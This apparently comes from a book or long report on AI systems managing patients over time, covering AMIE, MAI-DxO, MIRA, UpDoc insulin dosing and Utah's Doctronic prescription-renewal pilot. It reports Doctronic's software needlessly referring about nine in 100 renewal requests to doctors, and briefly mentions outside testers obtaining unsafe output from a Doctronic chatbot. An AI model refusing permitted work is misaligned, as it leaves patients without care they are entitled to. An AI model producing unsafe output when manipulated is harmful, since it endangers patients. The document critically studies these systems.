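Policies learned from patient records choose from a short list of actions. A GP's plan for Ruth in week 7 could have a dozen parts, including a blood test, a change of tablet, a review date and advice about breathlessness, and no set of records is large enough to estimate the value of every such combination. Language-model systems instead write the plan as text, using what the model learned in training and any guidelines the software supplies. They don't estimate how well the plan will work, so people have to judge it in some other way, and so far they have relied heavily on simulated patients.

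Google has published the design of one such system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), along with many of its prompts (the written instructions given to the model). An earlier version interviewed patients and suggested diagnoses. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also plans tests, treatment and follow-up over several visits. Nature published a later version of the study in June 2026, with some different figures.

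### What AMIE keeps between visits

AMIE consists of two agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. Both are built on Google's Gemini language models. The Dialogue Agent chats with the patient by text, and the management agent, or Mx Agent, writes the plan. Google separated them because a patient in a chat expects a reply within seconds, while a model takes much longer to work through several guidelines.

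The Dialogue Agent calls its model three times for every reply. In the first call, the model uses the conversation and the stored patient state to list up to five next steps, such as asking about family history or ending the visit. The second call drafts a message, and the third edits it, for example to remove a question the patient has already answered.

Google trained this agent partly on invented conversations. A larger Gemini model made up patients, outlined up to three visits for each, wrote the dialogue, then criticised and revised it. Google then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that raters, some of them clinicians and some language models, were predicted to prefer. Unlike the AI Clinician, AMIE was not trained on patient outcomes, so it could learn only to produce what raters liked.

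The patient state consists mainly of a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current management plan. A background process updates them during the chat and saves them for the next visit. To update the summary, the model receives the old summary and the conversation, and fills in fixed headings such as confirmed symptoms, symptoms the patient has denied, and current drugs. The prompt contains instructions to leave out any detail the patient has not mentioned and to note changes over time. In Ruth's case, a good summary would record that her ankles began to swell after she started amlodipine.

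Each new summary starts from the previous one, so a mistake can carry over from visit to visit. The prompt for the final edit tells the model never to ask for information it already has. If the summary wrongly stated that Ruth had her kidney test in week 0, AMIE might not ask about it in week 7. The model also receives the earlier conversations and could detect the conflict, but no step requires it to check for one. Mistakes can also affect the diagnosis list, because the prompt allows the model to stop listing alternatives once a diagnosis is confirmed. If AMIE marked the swelling as a side effect too early, heart failure could drop off the list.

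### From 627 guidelines to one plan

The Mx Agent receives the patient state and has access to 627 documents. Of these, 527 come from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines in the UK, and 100 from BMJ Best Practice, a reference tool for clinicians. Together they contain about 10.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The Gemini model could take in at most two million at once, so the agent has to search the documents first.

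Google had a model write a title and an abstract for every document in advance. For each patient, the Mx Agent writes up to five search queries. A separate program converts the queries and abstracts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings, then ranks the documents by how closely their abstracts match the queries. The software alternates between the two collections, taking the best matches until it has about 256,000 tokens, or six documents on average. The model reads these documents whole, whereas many other systems retrieve short extracts, which can separate a recommendation from its exceptions.

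On 20 scenarios set aside for development, the search found more than 90% of the guidelines that the scenario writers had listed as relevant. The model can neither follow nor cite a guideline that the search misses. If the queries for Ruth were all about heart failure, for example, the search might miss the guideline on high blood pressure.

While the search is running, the model writes four draft plans using the patient state but no guidelines. This saves time, and the drafts differ because the model's word choice is partly random. A final call then merges the drafts and the retrieved documents into one plan. Palepu and colleagues found that the drafts made the final plan more comprehensive. The merging prompt describes them as the work of "different clinicians", but they all come from one model with the same information about the patient. If that model is wrong about a drug, all four drafts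 may repeat the error, and the final call may treat the repetition as agreement. Merging can also combine steps that make sense only as alternatives, such as stopping Ruth's amlodipine and adding a water tablet for the swelling it caused.

The final plan has a fixed format. The model first writes an analysis of the patient and a list of goals, then three lists of actions: checks to make during the visit, tests to order afterwards, and treatments or advice. Software enforces the format through constrained decoding. At each step, it blocks any token that would break the format. Every action has a citation field that accepts only the IDs of retrieved documents, so the model cannot invent references, as language models often do.

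The system can still cite a real guideline that does not support the action, or leave the citation field empty. In one example plan, for a fictional man whose headaches and high blood pressure might be caused by a rare adrenal tumour, four of the 14 actions have no citation, including the painkiller and the follow-up appointment. The citations also point to whole documents, which are typically 30 to 50 pages long. A GP could quickly see which guideline the system relied on, but would need much longer to confirm that the system had applied it correctly.

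The full process takes about 80 seconds. Google had aimed for a minute at most, so that the conversation would not move too far ahead of the plan. Until the new plan is ready, the Dialogue Agent uses the last finished one. If Ruth mentioned breathlessness near the end of a chat, AMIE could give her advice from a plan made before she mentioned it.

Google used another Gemini model to help choose among several designs for AMIE. The model compared AMIE's plans with plans written by people and, in every category it judged, rated AMIE's higher on average 75% to 95% of the time. Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that such judges favour machine-written and longer text, so Google needed human raters to compare AMIE with doctors. The model's comparisons between versions of AMIE are more useful because the same bias affects both sets of plans. They suggest that the guidelines and the drafts each improved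 the plans.

### One hundred scenarios, three visits each

The main study used the format of medical exams in which students interview actors playing patients. Clinicians in Canada and India wrote 100 scenarios, each covering three visits, in five areas: heart disease, lung disease, digestive disease, neurology, and obstetrics, gynaecology and urology combined. The same actor played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each visit, AMIE or the physician filled in a form with possible diagnoses, relevant guidelines and a management plan. The physicians could consult the same 627 documents as AMIE. Ten specialists then rated the conversations and forms, also without knowing who had produced them.

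The figures below are the percentages of scenarios with a favourable rating, with AMIE first and the physicians second.

| What the specialists rated | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 88 v 74 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Treatments appropriate | No clear difference | 85 v 71 | No clear difference |
| Treatments precise enough | 94 v 67 | 90 v 70 | 91 v 70 |
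| Tests precise enough | 91 v 91 | 99 v 84 | 100 v 88 |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 89 v 75 | 91 v 76 | 93 v 81 |

The physicians did slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests at the second visit (83% against 79%) and the third (86% against 83%), but chance could easily explain gaps of that size. The paper's result for appropriate follow-up advice at the first visit looks like a misprint. It gives 100% for AMIE and 98% for the physicians, with a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a gap. AMIE and the physicians can have differed in only two of the 100 scenarios, which is far too few for a probability that low.

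The results in the Nature version are more favourable to AMIE. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* gives 95% for AMIE's overall plan at the first visit and 72% for the physicians'. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol gives 98% and 81% for the third visit. In the earlier paper, the physicians had caught up with AMIE by the third visit. Topol also mentions 30 physician raters, compared with ten specialists in the earlier paper, so different raters may account for some of the change.

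AMIE's most consistent advantage is the precision of its plans. In Topol's example, a physician wrote that the patient should have an antibiotic, whereas AMIE's plan specified amoxicillin, the dose, a seven-day course and a check for penicillin allergy. AMIE's version is more useful to a colleague who has to act on it. But part of this gap would probably disappear in a clinic, because a doctor who prescribes on a computer has to enter the drug and dose anyway. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics quoted by The Decoder, attributed many of the reported advantages to the precision and completeness of the plans, and saw less evidence of clear differences in clinical correctness.

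A precise dose can also be wrong. Google separately tested drug knowledge with 600 multiple-choice questions, based on US and British drug references and revised by pharmacists. On the harder questions, AMIE answered 57.9% correctly when it could search the references, and physicians who had the relevant drug label in front of them answered 47.8% correctly. On the easier ones, the scores were 73.8% and 67.4%, a gap that chance could explain. Google had selected questions that Gemini got wrong without the label, so the test was harder than everyday prescribing, and only three physicians in each country took it.

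Palepu and colleagues conclude that AMIE's plans were "non-inferior" to the physicians' plans. To show non-inferiority in a trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new treatment could be and still be acceptable, perhaps ten percentage points, and then show that the true difference is very unlikely to exceed that margin. The paper's statistical methods include no margin and test only for differences. Failing to find a clear difference is weaker evidence, because a small study can miss a large gap.

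AMIE was four points behind the physicians on inappropriate tests at the second visit. If the ratings differed in 30 of the 100 scenarios, with 17 favouring the physician and 13 favouring AMIE, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) would run from about 15 points worse than the physicians to 7 points better. AMIE would then fail a test that required it to be no more than ten points worse. It was level or ahead on most of the other measures, so the overall conclusion may well be right for these scenarios, but the study did not establish it in the usual way.

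### What the actors could not test

The scenarios fixed the patient's later symptoms, test results and response to treatment before the first chat began, so a choice at visit 1 could not make the patient worse at visit 2 or prevent a complication. In the terms used earlier, the next state *s′* hardly depended on the action *a*. The study tested whether AMIE could take in new information and revise a plan, which is a large part of managing a patient over time. It could not show what would happen to patients who followed AMIE's plans for three visits.

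Actors also make the task tidier than it is in practice. Some scenarios included several diseases or a patient who withheld information, but each had a definite diagnosis and a reference plan. The history between visits dealt mainly with the original complaint. In practice, Ruth might mention her ankles in passing while asking about her knee, and she might not have had the blood test the plan relied on.

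Text chat let Google hide who was replying, which would have been much harder over video. It also removed much of the information physicians normally use. In person, a GP can press Ruth's ankle to see if the dent remains, listen to her lungs and notice that she is out of breath after walking from the waiting room. The study therefore compared AMIE with doctors working under an unfamiliar restriction.

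The visits took place about two days apart, even when the scenario put weeks or months between them. Palepu and colleagues point out that this probably helped the physicians, who could still remember the patient. The study also left out the problems that make long gaps risky, since the same physician handled all three visits, nobody lost a result, and every patient came back. A stored patient state should be most useful when a different clinician takes over after six weeks, so the study may have underestimated both AMIE's usefulness and its risks.

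The physicians worked in Canada and India, but the specialists judged the plans against UK guidelines. Having the guidelines to hand would have helped, but the physicians had a median of nine years' experience, and a doctor who has used other guidelines for that long may write a sound plan that matches NICE less closely. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), doubted that closer adherence is always an advantage, because individual patients often need flexibility. Wei Xing, another expert quoted there, noted that doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's in an earlier study with real patients.

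### Choosing the next test and paying for it

AMIE's scenarios supplied test results at the start of each follow-up visit. In sequential diagnosis, by contrast, the doctor or program starts with very little information and must choose each question or test, pay for it, and decide when to stop. Suppose 10% of patients like Ruth have heart failure. A £30 blood test detects 95% of those cases but is also positive in 30% of the other patients, and a £200 heart scan shows definitively who has the condition. Scanning 1,000 patients would cost £200,000. If they all had the blood test first, 365 would test positive and need a scan, and the total would be £103,000. However, five patients with heart failure would be missed at first. Whether the saving justifies missing them depends on how soon they would come back.

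*Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of medical benchmarks for language models, found that models score significantly lower on the same cases when they have to gather the information themselves than when they are given all the facts.

To test this skill, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft converted 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). Each exercise begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The participant can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and releases a finding only when the participant asks for it. At first it replied "Not Available" when a test was not in the published case, but this revealed which tests were unlikely to lead to the diagnosis, so Microsoft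 had it invent a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

Another model scores the final answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct. Microsoft set the price of each visit at $300 and took test prices from a large US health system's price list. These prices discourage participants from ordering everything, but they don't account for pain, risk or waiting time.

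Microsoft also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) for the task. In it, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of three possible diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that best distinguish between these diagnoses. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. They debate, then agree to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. A separate cost tracker can hold the panel to a budget.

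| Who diagnosed the cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a simple prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, a later OpenAI model, with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

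With o3, the panel mainly saved money. With no spending limit, it cut costs by 40% compared with o3 alone and was about three percentage points more accurate, though the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. Nori and colleagues describe a patient who had drunk hand sanitiser in hospital. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

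The comparison with physicians is much less informative than the gap between 20% and 80% suggests. Seventeen of the 21 physicians worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had nobody to consult, and they could not use search engines, language models or other online medical information because the answers to these published cases are online. In practice, a GP would refer most of these patients to a specialist. The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the AI systems' percentages cover all 304. The systems did at least as well on those 56.

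The choice of cases is a bigger problem for primary care. Every patient in the benchmark had a disease that was hard to diagnose, and none was healthy or had something harmless, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system that keeps looking until it finds a rare disease will do well on this benchmark, but it would order many unnecessary tests for people who see a GP about tiredness. The benchmark also does not let the system wait two weeks and see the patient again.

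### MIRA and the simulated hospital

A third system, Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action (MIRA), goes further towards carrying out its own decisions. It works inside a simulated electronic health record, where it can order tests, prescribe drugs, plan procedures and admit patients. Dyke Ferber, Jakob Kather and colleagues published the design in Nature as *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, and TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) also describes it. The team rebuilt more than 500 real emergency department cases from hospital records. A second program played the patient, answering MIRA's questions from the documented history. MIRA and the physicians it was compared with used the same eleven tools, which offered more than 85,000 possible actions.

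According to The Decoder, MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 87.8% of the 311 cases that both it and the doctors completed, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists and junior doctors. All the cases came from eight disease categories. MIRA did best on appendicitis and pancreatitis, which usually show up clearly on tests. It did worst on pneumonia (72.4%) and urinary tract infections (77.6%), which GPs see far more often than appendicitis or pancreatitis.

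In reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain, Xing pointed out that MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests as the physicians. The extra results could explain some of its accuracy. Topol adds, however, that it ordered substantially fewer scans. The sequential diagnosis benchmark would have counted the cost of both the blood tests and the scans.

Topol reports that 99.8% of the 468 drugs MIRA ordered were right for the patient's condition and safe given their allergies, kidney function and other drugs, which leaves about one error. MIRA admitted every patient who needed it, but it also admitted more patients than the physicians did, and admitting more patients makes a missed admission less likely. The team also reported that a small share of patients would have received care that departed from best practice.

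The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of US hospital records. The models behind MIRA may have been trained on these records, or on papers about them, in which case its accuracy on new patients would be lower. Each case also covered only a single emergency visit. MIRA had to choose a sequence of tests and treatments within that visit, but it never had to review a patient weeks later and check whether its first plan had failed.

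### Older models and newer ones

All three studies used models that their makers have since replaced. AMIE's Dialogue Agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and MIRA on GPT-4o and o1-preview, all from 2024. Microsoft's best results came from o3, released in 2025. The gap between o3 and GPT-4o on Microsoft's benchmark gives some idea of how quickly models are improving. A system that carries a patient summary from visit to visit depends on the model not adding false statements to it. Palepu and colleagues note that, on a public test of how often models make this error in summaries, Gemini 1.5 Flash did so more than 5% of the time and its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.7%.

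Better models also reduce the benefit of AMIE's design. The Decoder reports that the guidelines, drafts and special training greatly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance, but when Google applied the same design to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, the advantage almost disappeared. On the drug questions, general-purpose models such as GPT-5 scored about as well as the full AMIE system. A practice might therefore do nearly as well with a strong general model and a set of guidelines. It would still need stored patient state and citations, because clinicians have to be able to see what the system relied on.

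Results from 2024 models probably understate how well current models would score in the same simulations. The simulations left out patients who forget their tablets or miss a review, so the results give little idea of how current models would do with them. Outside researchers can rerun MIRA with a newer model because its code is public, but they can't do this with AMIE because Google has not released its code or trained model.

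## Systems that adjust doses or renew prescriptions between visits

AMIE can propose a dozen actions for one patient, but people have to carry them out. Software that is allowed to act itself has so far been limited to adjusting the dose of one drug or renewing a prescription that a clinician has already written.

Dose adjustment, or titration, works as a control loop, like a thermostat that measures the temperature, compares it with a target, turns the heating on or off and measures again. The software measures blood sugar or blood pressure and uses a rule or a model to produce a dose instruction. The patient takes the dose, and the next reading shows the effect. The patient state may include only the current dose and a few recent readings, and the policy is often a rule that a clinician could write on one page.

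Too much insulin can make a person unconscious. A system that adjusts doses therefore needs a maximum dose, a maximum change per step, and rules for when to stop and call a clinician.

### One insulin dose over twelve days

Suppose that Ruth's diabetes gets worse a few years from now. She starts injecting a long-acting insulin every evening and measures her blood sugar every morning before breakfast. The numbers below are an illustration, not dosing advice. Her clinician has given the software these rules:

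- The starting dose is 10 units, and the target is a morning reading of 5 to 7 mmol/L.
- Every three days, average the last three readings. If the average is above target, raise the dose by 2 units. If it is below target, lower the dose by 2 units.
- With fewer than three readings, never raise the dose.
- After any reading below 4, cut the dose by 4 units, block further increases and alert the clinician.
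- Never go above 30 units.

| Days | Evening dose | Morning readings | Average | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 10 units | 11.2, 10.6, 10.9 | 10.9 | Raise to 12 units |
| 4–6 | 12 units | 9.8, none, 9.4 | Not used | Stay at 12 units |
| 7–9 | 12 units | 9.5, 9.1, 9.0 | 9.2 | Raise to 14 units |
| 10–12 | 14 units | 8.2, 7.9, 3.6 | 6.6 | Eat something sweet now; cut to 10 units; wait for the clinician |

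The software waits three days between changes because long-acting insulin takes several days to reach its full effect. If the software adjusted the dose after every reading, it would keep raising the dose before the last increase had taken full effect.

The two readings from days 4 to 6 average 9.6, which would have justified an increase. The rule delays the increase because Ruth may have felt shaky on the morning she missed a reading. On day 12 the average is 6.6, well within the target, so a program that used only averages would have kept Ruth on the dose that took her reading down to 3.6.

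The software can't determine why Ruth's blood sugar fell. She may have skipped supper or injected twice. Worsening kidney function could also be the cause, because the kidneys help clear insulin from the body. If she skipped supper, the clinician can restart the insulin dose increases. If her kidneys are the cause, she needs less insulin and a review of her metformin and ramipril.

High readings can also be misleading. If Ruth's blood sugar were high because she had forgotten several injections, raising the prescribed dose could harm her once she started taking it regularly. The software therefore needs data on what she actually injected.

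### UpDoc and the limits a clinician sets

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one such product, UpDoc, on 23 December 2025. It gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the FDA's clearance documents (2025), the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment rule and the blood sugar targets. The clinician also decides how the software should respond to low readings, high readings and symptoms. Patients report their readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses by voice, chat or typing, and a glucose meter can send readings directly. UpDoc requires a prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

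UpDoc doesn't diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports one that the plan covers, the software follows the plan, which may change the dose. If the plan doesn't cover it, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The lock prevents a dose increase while the symptom is unexplained. But the patient will probably still need insulin that evening, so someone has to respond quickly.

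The company announced UpDoc in June 2026 and described it as the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind with language models that patients use directly, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). The language model handles the conversation, and a separate program calculates the dose. This separation seems to make such a product easier to validate, according to a law firm cited by Digital Health Insights. In AMIE, by contrast, the language model writes the treatment plan itself. UpDoc's design still depends on the model recording readings accurately. If the model recorded a blood sugar reading of 4.1 as 14.1, the program could follow its rule correctly and raise the dose of a patient whose blood sugar was already nearly too low.

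FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an insulin-dosing service whose phone app FDA cleared in 2019 (Caffrey, 2019, *FDA Clears Phone App for d-Nav Insulin Guidance Service*). FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company instead supplied software documentation and usability studies, in which patients and clinicians completed the critical tasks safely. The clearance is therefore good evidence that people can operate UpDoc, but not that it improves their blood sugar.

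From March 2021 to December 2022, Stanford researchers ran a randomised trial of a voice assistant for managing long-acting insulin. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, Innolitics describes this trial as the clinical origin of UpDoc and considers insulin dosing a narrow use with well-controlled risks. Because the trial ended three years before UpDoc was cleared, its results may not apply fully to the product patients now use.

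The FDA also approved a list of changes that the company can make without applying again, such as changes to the default target range, the number of readings in an average and the highest dose that a clinician can set. These settings affect safety. If Ruth's software had needed only two readings for an average, it would have raised her dose on day 6. The company must test each change and tell users about it. The software must always produce the same dose from the same inputs.

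### Why a renewal is a clinical decision

A renewal authorises more of a drug at the same dose. It often involves no new measurement, so although the decision looks simpler than titration, the person authorising it may have little idea how well the drug is working.

Suppose Ruth asks for another three months of amlodipine. A GP who opens her record can see that her kidney test is overdue, ask about the swelling in her ankles and decide to stop the drug. If the GP approves the request without looking, the swelling will probably continue. Some drugs also have an end date. Many patients take clopidogrel, which helps to prevent blood clots, for about a year after getting a stent in a heart artery. A GP who reviews a renewal request in month 13 can notice that the course has ended.

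Clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Running out of tablets can also harm patients. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. Better access to renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, co-founder of the AI company Doctronic, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

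Software that asks every patient about side effects could still be safer than a clinician who signs prescriptions in a hurry, depending on what information the software can get about the patient.

### What Doctronic can renew in Utah

In January 2026, Utah's government announced a pilot of automated prescription renewals with Doctronic. State and federal laws don't normally allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a rule for a limited period if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

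The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the signed terms, which took effect on 24 October 2025 for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. Doctronic may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The list also excludes injections and short courses of antibiotics.

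The patient first proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or label. Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a network with records of patients' prescriptions, for a newer prescription. Next, the software asks about the following:

- the drug, its dose and the reason for taking it
- how well it is working
- side effects and related symptoms
- other drugs, supplements and allergies
- recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had

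If the answers fit the guidelines, the software recommends a renewal. It passes the case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the patient's condition is complicated or Surescripts has a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

All three of Ruth's original drugs are on the list, although the office writes in the memorandum that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Ramipril and metformin both need it, and the memorandum gives metformin as an example of a drug for which kidney results matter. Doctronic asks about tests, but the Surescripts record does not reliably include the results. Ruth could honestly answer that her last kidney test was normal but forget that it was 16 months ago. Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can take a patient's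 blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a close relative of ramipril, but Doctronic cannot.

The office acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term conditions, which are the pilot's main focus. It considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record, or a video or phone appointment, before renewal, but decided against it partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline. The office also argued that a strict requirement would add little safety because the pilot's drug list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most. That argument is weak because the list includes metformin, ramipril and several water tablets.

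The office also proposed extra checks for some drugs. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, and would see a doctor after about 90 days for a review that includes kidney function. Those on chlorthalidone, a water tablet, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal. These checks would provide some of the measurements the loop lacks. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, later recorded that one drug had been removed but did not name it.

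### Whether a doctor still checks each renewal

Under the agreement, a doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor checks every renewal afterwards. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

News reports have described the pilot inconsistently. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described renewals "without physician involvement", but also reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026), published a day after the announcement, reported that humans would oversee the early renewals and the system would work autonomously later.

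Doctors approved every renewal in Utah's pilot until at least the summer, and probably into October. On 21 April, a doctor was approving each one before it reached a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state's May memorandum also describes the pilot as in its first phase. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) still referred to renewals "without a doctor", but Fierce Healthcare reported that the first phase was continuing seven months into the pilot and quoted Pavelle as saying that doctors remained "in the loop". On 12 October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reported that the state still planned to reduce human oversight.

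### The first five months of results

The state published results in May. Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewal for 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the 72 agreed with about 66 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other six. A second doctor approved about four of those six, leaving about two that neither doctor approved. Doctors thought the software was right to pass on about 19 of the 28 requests and too cautious with about nine.

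The state reports that the first doctor agreed with 91% of these renewals, and that at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. The second figure could not be lower than the first, because the second doctor saw only the renewals the first had not approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

A bigger weakness is that the doctors judged each case from the information the software had collected. If Ruth's ankles never came up in the chat, both doctors could approve her amlodipine and count as agreeing with the software. Yesil makes the related point that agreement measures whether the software followed the protocol, not whether patients avoided harm over time.

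About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with reviewing doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office did not have robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* reports that outside testers obtained unsafe output from a separate Doctronic chatbot. It also reports Pavelle's response that the system blocks requests for opioids, so no prescription resulted.

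Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office has said it is in no hurry to reduce caution. Approving more requests would help the nine patients in every 100 whom the software referred to a doctor unnecessarily, but it could also mean approving requests from some of the 19 who needed a doctor.

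The 3% of recommended renewals that neither doctor approved will matter more once doctors check fewer renewals. At the same rate, 10,000 recommended renewals would include about 300 such cases, and doctors who checked 5% to 10% of renewals would see only 15 to 30 of them. Not all 300 patients would be harmed, since the doctors may only have wanted a test result, but most would get their drugs before anyone asked for one.

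### The medical board's objections

The state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the agreement with Doctronic. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the division, learned of the agreement only after the service was live. On 20 April, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that each renewal requires a doctor to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

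The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the service met the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. Officials also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

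The state answered the request for an immediate suspension better than it answered the board's clinical argument. A doctor's approval makes the first phase safer, but the pilot is meant to find out whether that approval is necessary. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected in May that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The health law scholar Michelle Mello, quoted by TechTarget, warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved tool and faces less scrutiny than it did the first time.

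The state's comparison with existing practice is a stronger argument. Utah already allows pharmacists to supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount they last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth doctors also renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. But a pharmacist can speak to the patient in person and may remember them, as the office acknowledges. An emergency refill also covers a short gap, while Doctronic can supply 90 days at a time, though the agreement limits how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician.

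### Later pilots and the federal programme for heart care

Utah has since made another agreement, with Legion Health. Yesil names two more participants: August AI, which is moving into renewals for chronic disease, and Nolla Health, which is moving into first prescriptions for acne. In its slides, the state also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals. First prescriptions are a larger step than renewals because the patient has no history with the drug. When Doctronic renews a drug, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment, and the patient has usually taken the drug for some time without serious trouble.

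ARPA-H, the federal health research agency, has launched a programme called ADVOCATE to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease, according to Fierce Healthcare. The Spokesman-Review reports more than $50 million in planned awards, apparently under the same programme, for conversational software that can deliver heart care. For instance, a chatbot might take the call when someone reports symptoms of a heart attack. Doctronic is among the companies supporting the effort.

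Heart care is harder to automate than insulin dosing because several drugs affect the same organs. Suppose one program raised Ruth's ramipril because her blood pressure was high, while another started a water tablet because her ankles were swollen. Each change could be within its program's limits, but together they could lower her blood pressure too far and strain her kidneys. The software would have to adjust the drugs together and need a recent kidney test result before changing either.

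## How an early error affects later decisions

If each step in a sequence of decisions has an independent 5% chance of error, 40% of ten-step sequences contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If somebody checks every step and catches 70% of the errors, 1.5% of steps still go wrong, and 14% of these sequences contain at least one uncaught error.

This arithmetic assumes that errors at different steps are independent. In practice, a later visit can correct an earlier error, and one error can cause the next. A carried-over error is a mistake at one step that changes the information or options at later steps. For example, if the GP in week 7 wrongly attributes Ruth's swollen ankles to her heart, the pharmacist in week 9 will read a different record and choose among different drugs.

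### How long a wrong diagnosis lasts

The harm from a wrong working diagnosis depends on how long it lasts as well as on how often one arises. Let *p* be the probability that a correct diagnosis turns wrong at a visit, and *r* the probability that the next visit corrects a wrong one. Let *w* be the share of visits with a wrong diagnosis. In the long run, as many diagnoses go wrong as come right, so (1 − *w*)*p* = *wr*, which gives

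*w* = *p* / (*p* + *r*).

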